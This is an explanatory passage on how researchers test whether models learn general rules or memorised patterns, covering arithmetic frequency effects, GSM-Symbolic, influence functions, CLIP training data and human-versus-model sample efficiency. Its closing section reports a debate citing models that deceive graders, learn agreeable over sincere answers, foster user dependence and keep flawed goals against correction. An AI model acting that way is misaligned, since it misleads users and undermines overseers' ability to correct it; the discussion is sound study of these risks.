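Researchers can repeat a fine-tuning run with different examples, but they can rarely afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model. Instead, they usually compare the finished model's errors with the contents of its training data. Most of the models below date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores do not represent current models.

### Common and rare numbers

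Arithmetic is a convenient test because the right answer doesn't depend on how often anyone has written about the numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and a public pretraining corpus of 800 gigabytes. They counted how often each number appeared in the corpus, then asked the model questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They measured the effect of frequency as

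Δ = accuracy with the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy with the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems containing the most frequent 10% of numbers than on those containing the least frequent 10%. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the corpus, so the model had processed all of them often.

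A model that had stored the answers to common arithmetic problems would produce a gap like this. A fragment matcher would too, since Chang and colleagues' networks got the best-supported inputs right first. But a model with a general method could also produce it, if it applied the method less reliably to rare numbers. Suppose the method has three steps, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time with common numbers and 70% of the time with rare ones. It will then get 86% of the products right with common numbers (0.95³) and 34% with rare ones (0.7³), a gap of over 50 points, even though it uses the same method for both.

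Frequency is also confounded with difficulty, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easier to multiply. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J's accuracy with 24 and with 23 differed by more than 20 points, though the numbers are almost the same size. Still, Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that other factors may be involved.

If GPT-J were looking up stored products, its accuracy should depend more on how often the two numbers appear together than on how often the first appears at all. The researchers measured both, counting two numbers as together if they were within five words of each other. With two examples in the prompt, Δ was 79.3 points for pairs, only slightly more than the 77.6 for the first number alone. It was 89.9 when they counted how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. These results are weak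 evidence for or against lookup, because common numbers also form common pairs, and two numbers can appear close together in text unrelated to multiplication.

A frequency effect can disappear without any change to the model. On one of the easier tasks, GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With two examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 76.5% and the gap, Δ, was 38.8 points. With eight, accuracy was 99.6% and Δ was zero. Someone who had tested GPT-J only with two examples might have concluded that it had no general rule for the task. However, the gap has to disappear once nearly every answer is right, and on harder conversions it often grew as accuracy rose. For minutes to seconds, going from two examples to 16 raised accuracy from 25.5% to 58.4% and Δ from 62.5 to 82.7 points.

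### Likely and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect such effects. Because language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, the paper predicts that their accuracy will depend on how probable the answer is, even on tasks with only one right answer, such as forming an acronym. It predicts a smaller effect from the probability of the input. The paper's tests supported these predictions. For instance, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher far more accurately when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words.

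A model can use a general procedure and still be sensitive to how probable a word is. Suppose a model decodes a message imperfectly, so that its decoding favours the correct word over a wrong one by 4 to 1. If the wrong word is ten times as common in that position, the combined odds favour it by 10 to 4. If the correct word is ten times as common, the combined odds favour it by 40 to 1. The decoding contributes equally in both cases. If the decoding favoured the correct word by 1,000 to 1, the model would choose that word in either case.

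On this account, the effect should shrink in models that calculate more reliably, and it seems to have done so. In 2024 the same team tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It far outperformed earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but still did better when the answer was probable. A frequency effect therefore shows that a model's answers depend on something irrelevant to the task, but not whether the model also has a general procedure.

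### School problems with new numbers

When researchers don't have a model's training data, they can take a problem the model has probably seen and change its details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *GSM-Symbolic* with GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models.

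Scores varied between versions of the problems, although the steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems may have leaked into the training data, and conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

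Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argue that such studies need more careful statistics, and GSM-Symbolic is their example. A short calculation shows why this matters. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. This is an upper estimate, because the expected range is smaller if the model is much more reliable on some questions than others. The ranges of 12 and 15 points could therefore come from scattered errors alone. These errors still need an explanation, since the models always gave their most probable answer and only the names and numbers had changed. But the range adds little to what the average score shows.

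The higher scores on the original problems are harder to dismiss. If each model's original score were equally likely to fall above or below the middle of its scores on the new versions, at least 21 of 25 would fall above it only about once in 2,200 tries. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score higher on them. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing numbers from similar ranges, and they checked that the models could still do the arithmetic. Leaked problems remain a plausible explanation, though some models, including GPT-4o, scored only negligibly lower on the new versions.

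They also made the problems longer by adding clauses, and found that accuracy fell faster with each addition. They take this as a sign of pattern matching, because the number of steps grows only linearly. But they acknowledge that an added clause doesn't necessarily add exactly one step. In their example about the price of a phone call, one added clause gives a discount only if the bill exceeds $10, which requires a comparison as well as a multiplication.

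### Five small kiwis

The study's largest effect, which sampling error can't explain, came from adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. These remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, for one model by over 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

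Mirzadeh and colleagues call this pattern matching too, but their own explanation fits misgeneralisation at least as well. They suggest that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, those problems are ambiguous data, because they fit both the intended rule, "use the numbers that matter", and the rule "use every number". A problem with an irrelevant number is a disambiguating example. The two models that subtracted the kiwis otherwise did the calculation correctly, as they would if they were competently following the wrong rule. A proper test would check whether one such rule predicts most of a model's wrong answers across the whole set.

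The researchers also tried to correct the models by putting eight solved problems in the prompt. Each contained an irrelevant remark, which should have shown that such remarks can be ignored. Llama3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. As with inoculation, a strong bias towards the wrong rule could explain why the examples did not help. When the prompt instead contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark, most of the drop in accuracy remained, although some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better.

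*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, re-examines the same claims using frontier models from 2026. Its author notes that people still commonly cite the 2024 study, and had found no later work that explicitly tested whether its claims still hold. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and generated questions, so a newer model could have trained on them. A high score on those questions would therefore be weaker evidence that the model learned the intended rule than a high score on new problems with a new kind of irrelevant remark.

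### Tracing an answer to its documents

A more direct method is to estimate which training documents affected a particular answer. Researchers would ideally remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Influence functions approximate this without retraining. If training gave document z slightly more weight, the log-probability of an answer a would change roughly in proportion to

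I(z, a) = ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z).

The two gradients are the directions in which the model's parameters would move to make the answer and the document, respectively, more probable. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which moving the parameters changes the loss little. The influence is large if learning to predict the document also makes the answer more probable.

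*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to estimate which pretraining documents most affected models' answers to factual and simple mathematical questions. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents differed from question to question. For mathematical questions, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer. Many of them showed how to do the calculation, for instance with a formula or code, and a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence the answers to others of the same type.

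This is good evidence that the models had not simply stored the answers to the mathematical questions. It also complements frequency counts, which can't distinguish a document that supplies an answer from one that demonstrates a method. But it doesn't show that the method was the intended one, because documents that taught an unintended method, such as using every number in a problem, would also influence many questions at once.

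The estimates are also uncertain. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it, and they can examine only a sample of the pretraining text. Paulo and colleagues could check similar estimates by retraining in their fine-tuning experiments on Olmo, whose training data are public, but nobody can easily do the same for pretraining at full scale.

### Sketches in CLIP's training data

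Smaller models can be a useful exception, because researchers can afford to retrain them without part of their data. They have done this with CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learns to match images with captions. CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier classifiers, which were mostly trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images, mainly photographs. Sketches were out-of-distribution for those classifiers, but CLIP's training data came from the web and may have included many sketches.

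Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first confirmed that CLIP's accuracy depends on how closely test images resemble its training data. On a standard set of test sketches, accuracy was about 35% for sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% for those with a near-duplicate. They then trained new versions of CLIP on ImageNet and about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and removed every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This left the test sketches no more similar to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet.

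The procedure removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Repeating it for a test set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, score about 14% on the sketches. Close resemblance to test images therefore seemed to explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

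A year later, much of the same team reached a less favourable conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They found that the earlier procedure had left at least 11 million renditions in the training data. That procedure would remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test sketch, but not sketches of other things. So they trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions and used it to build a training set of 57 million natural images. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained on three sets of this size.

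| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as those trained on random samples, although accuracy on natural images hardly differed. This figure stayed much the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so more natural images alone did not close the gap.

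The two experiments are compatible. CLIP doesn't need a training image that closely resembles the test image, but it does need other images in a similar style. It may recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, which would resemble the swapping of fragments within coverage. The 2023 paper leaves this question open. Either way, whether a test counts as out-of-distribution depends on what researchers remove from the training data, because test images with no near-duplicates in that data can still be similar to it in style.

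Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. Pretraining has a similar effect on inoculation.

### Ten disambiguating sentences or fifty

The size of a dataset can be a misleading measure of the evidence it contains. In the earlier choice between the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule, if 0.1% of 10,000 sentences from the web are disambiguating, the set contains 10 such sentences, while 1,000 sentences selected so that 5% are disambiguating contain 50. The smaller set therefore provides five times as much evidence about the rule. The nearest-noun rule also gets 99.9% of the large set right but only 95% of the small one, so switching to the subject rule would raise a model's training accuracy more on the small set.

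Mistakes in the data can widen the difference. People write sentences such as "The boat near the islands are white", which support the nearest-noun rule. If three of the 10 disambiguating sentences in the web text contain this mistake, they cancel three of the other seven, leaving only four sentences' worth of evidence for the right rule. If one model learned the wrong rule from the large set and another learned the right rule from the small one, a researcher who compared only the total sizes of the sets might credit the second model with a better inductive bias. However, the small set contains fewer different nouns and sentence types, so a model trained on it might learn the right rule but apply it only to those.

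Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that the source of the data can matter more than the amount. They trained CLIP models on image collections from six sources, including the photo-sharing site Flickr, Wikipedia and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from the discussion site Reddit gave the highest effective robustness for objects in unusual positions and settings.

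Adding data from a second source can make a model less robust than training on the better source alone, even when the added data are new and varied. The researchers trained models on a mix of 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, and these models were less robust than those trained on 15 million images from the better source. Using all 30 million images from both sources gave the same intermediate robustness as the smaller mix.

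They explain this with a simplified model in which a linear classifier separates two classes. In slightly changed notation, its accuracy on test i satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = cos(θᵢ, θ) × ρᵢ × ρ × √(n/d) / ξ.

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations above chance. The direction that separates the classes is θ in the training data and θᵢ in the test, and ρ and ρᵢ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each. There are n training examples with d features, and ξ depends on the training method. Dividing the formula for a new test (2) by the formula for the original one (1) gives

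(cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂) / (cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁).

The number of examples cancels out of this ratio. If the ratio is 0.5 and the classifier scores 84% on the original test, one standard deviation above chance, it will score 69% on the new test. With four times as many examples, the scores rise to 98% and 84%, but the relationship between them stays the same. Only training data with a different θ can change that relationship, and a mixture of two sources has a θ between theirs. Real networks aren't linear classifiers, but the formula shows how a model could keep improving on new data without becoming more robust in this sense.

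### Robustness from 2.4 million images

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues tested how far a well-chosen dataset could replace a large one in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). They assembled JANuS, a partly human-labelled dataset for recognising 100 kinds of object. A standard image classifier trained on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million. The table shows results for the same classifier design, with accuracy outside ImageNet averaged over four tests that include sketches and renditions.

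| Training data | Approximate number of images | Accuracy on ImageNet's 100 classes | Average accuracy on the four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with more images from Flickr | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| Larger ImageNet collection | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

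A classifier trained on the 1.2 million JANuS images did much better on the other tests than one trained on ten times as many images from the larger ImageNet collection, although it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet itself.

However, the comparison with CLIP makes the small dataset look better than it is. All the JANuS images are supposed to show one of the 100 objects in the test, while CLIP's 400 million images cover all kinds of things that people post online, so the two datasets differ much less in relevant data than in total size. JANuS also includes images from LAION, which contains many renditions, so some of its advantage on sketches may have the same cause as CLIP's.

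Feuer and colleagues conclude that more data reliably improves robustness, which seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because Feuer and colleagues mainly report accuracy on the other tests, not effective robustness. Their larger datasets also added new sources, so the improvement can't all be due to the number of images.

The classifier's design mattered. After training on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, an older design called VGG-16 scored 25% on sketches, while a newer one called VOLO scored 55%.

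## Comparisons with human learners

Feuer and colleagues could compare two classifier designs fairly because both had learned from the same images. Comparing models with people is much harder. Researchers can't give a child the same training data as a language model, and they don't agree on how to count the data a child learns from. They still compare the two because the large gap in data seems to suggest that people learn rules, while models store examples.

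### A lifetime of words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares the total amount of data that people and leading models learn from. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as much.

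He also doubts that models have become much more efficient learners in recent years. In his view, developers have mostly improved the data. They hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

If Patel is right, a model's success on a task is weaker evidence that it learned a general rule, because its training probably included close relatives of the test question. But the amount of data alone isn't enough to tell what the model learned. The small networks that learned to add modulo 113 also needed many examples, yet they learned a general method.

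### Would a much larger model need less data?

Patel argues that the brain's size can't explain why people learn from so much less data than AI models. Larger models usually need less data to reach the same loss, and he counts about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) in the brain, against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. But he argues that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

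This can be checked with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

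The computation used in training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between parameters and data gives a lower loss for the same computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the condition for this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At this point, the size term is β/α times as large as the data term. With unlimited parameters the size term vanishes, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old value. The data needed therefore falls by a factor of

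(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

A, B and E drop out, so only the two exponents matter, and several papers have estimated them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published constants fitted those points badly, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of text, with the two exponents set equal.

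| Source of the constants | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |

Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly too high. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, its size term is about 0.082 and its data term about 0.075. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.157 for the same loss. That would take about 190 billion tokens, roughly 7 times fewer than Chinchilla used but still nearly a thousand times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

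The limit applies only to compute-optimal models, however. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The LLaMA model's size accounts for about 71% of its removable loss with the original constants and 85% with the revised ones, so enlarging it could save much more data than enlarging a compute-optimal model. By the same formula, unlimited parameters would reduce the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on about 78-fold with the original constants and 166-fold with the revised ones. A model would still need 90 to 190 billion tokens, so Patel's conclusion holds even though the saving is larger than his factor of ten.

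These figures are rough. They extrapolate to infinite size from runs that used at most 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula isn't very good at predicting the loss of larger runs from smaller ones. The formula also describes only the kind of model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Patel takes the result as a sign that people are on a different scaling curve, which could mean they have a better learning method, better prior knowledge, or both.

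### Games without familiar cues

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post compares the driving lessons to fine-tuning after a very long pretraining run.

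The best evidence for this comparison comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions with different pictures but the same underlying game. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

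| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
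| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay. The average time may therefore understate the difficulty.

The changes might also have made the pictures harder for any learner to process. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the agent. It took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional design treats similar-looking things similarly. So the agent also had an inductive bias, though a much weaker one than people.

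These experiments show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but not that it accounts for the whole gap. In the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the original pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Hiding the cues therefore reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and games in general, and nobody can remove all of that knowledge to measure the gap that would remain.

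Prior knowledge can also lead people to the wrong goal. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players pursued the wrong goal quickly and competently, which looks a lot like misgeneralisation.

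### Does a child have more data than a model?

The LessWrong post also points out that children learn from much more than words. Its appendix estimates how much information reaches the brain from the eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries roughly 10 bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same things, so the post adds only 20% for it. Over 12 years, or about 200 million waking seconds, this gives

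10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that collection.

The ratio of human to model data depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 4 if each token counts as the 16 bits needed to store it, and rises to about 170 with figures that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used in 2024. Patel counts sensory experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, so a person would have hundreds or thousands of times less data than the model. The two sides therefore disagree about which learner has more data, and any sample efficiency calculated from such totals mostly reflects the choice of unit.

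Patel has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the unit. People who are blind or deaf receive far less sensory data but are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same objection in the comments on the post. He thinks more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, but people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. He adds that a fair comparison would also count the images in the model's training data.

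This is strong evidence against treating every bit of visual input as equivalent to a bit of text, but weaker evidence against the importance of experience in general, because a blind child still spends years handling objects and dealing with people.

### Evolution, brain size and driving lessons

Evolution might have done some of the learning in advance. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained model. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to good settings and goals for learning. The LessWrong post largely agrees that the genome can't contain much detailed knowledge, but suggests that inborn rewards such as curiosity help people learn from less data.

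The post also uses brain size to explain the gap. It treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter and puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest models. By the loss formula, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger would reduce the data it needs only about fourfold. Size is a more plausible explanation for self-driving cars. By the post's calculation, the computer in a Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. A model that small may need a huge amount of driving data to compensate.

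Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a car company's entire dataset is unfair, since the teenager also has life experience, but claims that current methods would fail even in a fair test. In such a test, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. If an existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argues, somebody would already have done it, because it would be much easier than what the car companies do now.

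The post concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but disagrees that the approach would be so much easier, partly because the resulting model might be too large for a car. It gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

They also disagree about whether imagined experience should count. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead. According to the post, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Byrnes thinks such techniques are useful when real data are scarce but mostly irrelevant to a comparison with people. Someone who replays a chess game in their head has stopped paying attention to their surroundings, so imagined experience replaces real experience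 instead of adding to it. He would therefore count a program's practice inside its own model towards its total experience.

### One ranking, three ways to learn it

Experiments with matched data avoid many of these problems. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) gave 72 people and three language models the same short lesson. The models date from 2024 and have 67 to 70 billion parameters, so they are well behind current ones.

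The lesson was a made-up ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Learners judged whether sentences such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" were true, and then saw the right answer. The sentences compared only neighbours in the ranking, and the two names in each of the four pairs always appeared in the same order. Each pair had a "better" and a "worse" version, which made eight sentences, and learners saw these repeatedly in shuffled order.

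The models learned either by fine-tuning on the sentences or from the sentences and answers in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, they passed 90% accuracy within two repetitions. People took ten repetitions on average, and fine-tuning took 35.

The same models were therefore faster than people by one method and slower by the other, so a model has no single sample efficiency to compare with a person's. Prompting also gave the models an advantage, because the prompt contained every earlier answer, while people had to remember theirs. The speed of fine-tuning depends on its settings, which Han and McClelland chose after trying only a few combinations.

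The learners then judged sentences about every possible pair in both orders, including pairs separated by one, two or three people in the ranking.

| Type of question | People | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the lesson | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| The same pairs with the names reversed | High | Chance |
| One or two people between the pair | High | Between chance and near-perfect |
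| Three people between the pair | High | Clearly better than with one or two between |

Overall, people scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when it put Presley first. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73% respectively. Models with the examples in the prompt did better than the fine-tuned ones but worse than people.

The fine-tuned models' results look more like shallow pattern matching than like a wrong rule about chess. The models had learned the training sentences perfectly, but couldn't answer when the names changed places. If they had worked through the ranking step by step, the pair at opposite ends should have been the hardest, but it was easier than the pairs in between. Han and McClelland suggest that the people at the two ends are easier to learn about. The person at the top is better in every training comparison and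 the person at the bottom is always worse, so a model could answer correctly just by associating each name with winning or losing.

Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants because they hadn't learned the training sentences well enough, so the human scores describe only successful learners. They conclude that prior expectations influenced people less than models, because only the models' drop was statistically significant. But people's average fell by 4.6 points and the fine-tuned models' by 5.8, and a sample of 54 people is too small to establish that the two drops differ.

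How people represented the lesson also mattered. The 37 of 54 who said they had the full ranking in mind during the test scored about 10 points higher than the others. One of the models answered almost perfectly when the researchers put the finished ranking in the prompt, so it could use the right representation but hadn't formed it from the separate sentences.

### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

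If a model had learned the same rule as people, it should tend to fail on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this called error consistency. Suppose a person and a model classify the same images, with accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a proportion

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

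of the images. If c_obs is the proportion on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 60. By chance, they should match (both right or both wrong) on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the images. If they match on 60 images, κ is 0.04/0.44, or 0.09. If they match on 70, it is 0.32. The person gets 20 more images right than the model, so they can match on at most 80, and κ can't exceed 0.55.

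Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency (κ), the extent to which two observers make errors on the same images beyond what chance predicts, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged 0.331 between two people, but was only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. All the networks had trained on ImageNet.

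The researchers infer that people and these networks use very different strategies. This is reasonable, since similar strategies should produce similar errors. But similar errors wouldn't establish a similar strategy, because two different strategies can fail on the same images. The high agreement between networks also doesn't show whether they are misgeneralising or matching shallow patterns, because networks that had all learned one wrong rule would make the same errors, and so would networks that had all matched the same surface features of the same training set.

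Geirhos's 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, included models trained on up to hundreds of millions of images. In many cases, training sets ten to a thousand times larger made the models' errors more consistent with people's, though people still agreed with each other considerably more. A large training set wasn't enough on its own, since a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 design did fairly poorly on most of the tests. Larger collections also contain more kinds of image, so it's hard to tell whether the models had learned a more human rule or had just trained on pictures more like the test images.

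*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) still found a difference between people and models. It gave both six chart-reading tests, and every model's errors matched people's far less well than people's errors matched each other's. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, came closest, so these results are already old.

The human standard also varies with how distorted the images are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares errors on mildly and severely distorted images, and also measures whether two observers choose the same wrong answer, which κ doesn't measure. People shared far fewer of their wrong answers on severely distorted images than on mildly distorted ones, which limits how closely a model's errors can match people's on those images.

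### Would a more efficient learner have better goals?

AI safety researchers debated online in 2026 whether models that learned from as few examples as people do would also be less likely to learn the wrong goals. One side argued that learning from fewer examples would improve a model's abilities but do little to improve its goals, because a lack of data isn't what causes models to learn the wrong ones.

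Their first reason is that almost any training makes a model more capable, even when its designers have misunderstood what they are rewarding. For example, a model has to become more capable to deceive its graders. Training improves a model's goals only if the feedback favours exactly the right ones. If graders slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the goal of being agreeable earns the highest score, and a more efficient learner might just learn that goal sooner.

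They also argue that capable models tend to correct mistakes in their abilities but not in their goals. If a model has learned the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2 and uses it to simulate a bridge, the results will be wrong, and a capable model can look for the cause. But if a model has learned to make people dependent on it as well as to be nice to them, nothing in the outside world will show that the first goal was a mistake, and the model will judge any change by the goals it already has.

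People are offered as an example of this difference. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape predators but doesn't help in a maths test, so people try to stay calm. Evolution also gave people sexual desire because it led to children, but people then invented contraception, and few of them feel any need to correct the desire. By this argument, human sample efficiency didn't keep human goals in line with the process that produced them.

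The other side replied that a model that needed fewer examples would let developers spend more effort checking each one. If a careful check takes five minutes, checking 100,000 examples would take more than 8,000 hours, and checking 500 would take about 42. They also suggested that a concept of human values learned from billions of tokens might be more fragile than one learned efficiently. Ideally, a few good examples would teach the model to act on the concept it already has, instead of giving it a long list of special cases.

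Checking the examples would help most with answers that are plainly wrong or that graders liked for bad reasons. It would help less with ambiguous data, where every example can be correct. A reviewer could have read all ten of Gopher's examples in a few minutes without finding a mistake, because the problem was a missing example.

Each remaining mistake also matters more in a small dataset, and a few hundred bad examples are enough to cause emergent misalignment. But a more efficient learner should need fewer examples to tell the right rule from the wrong one, unless it is strongly biased towards the wrong rule, as the people who ran straight to the princess were.
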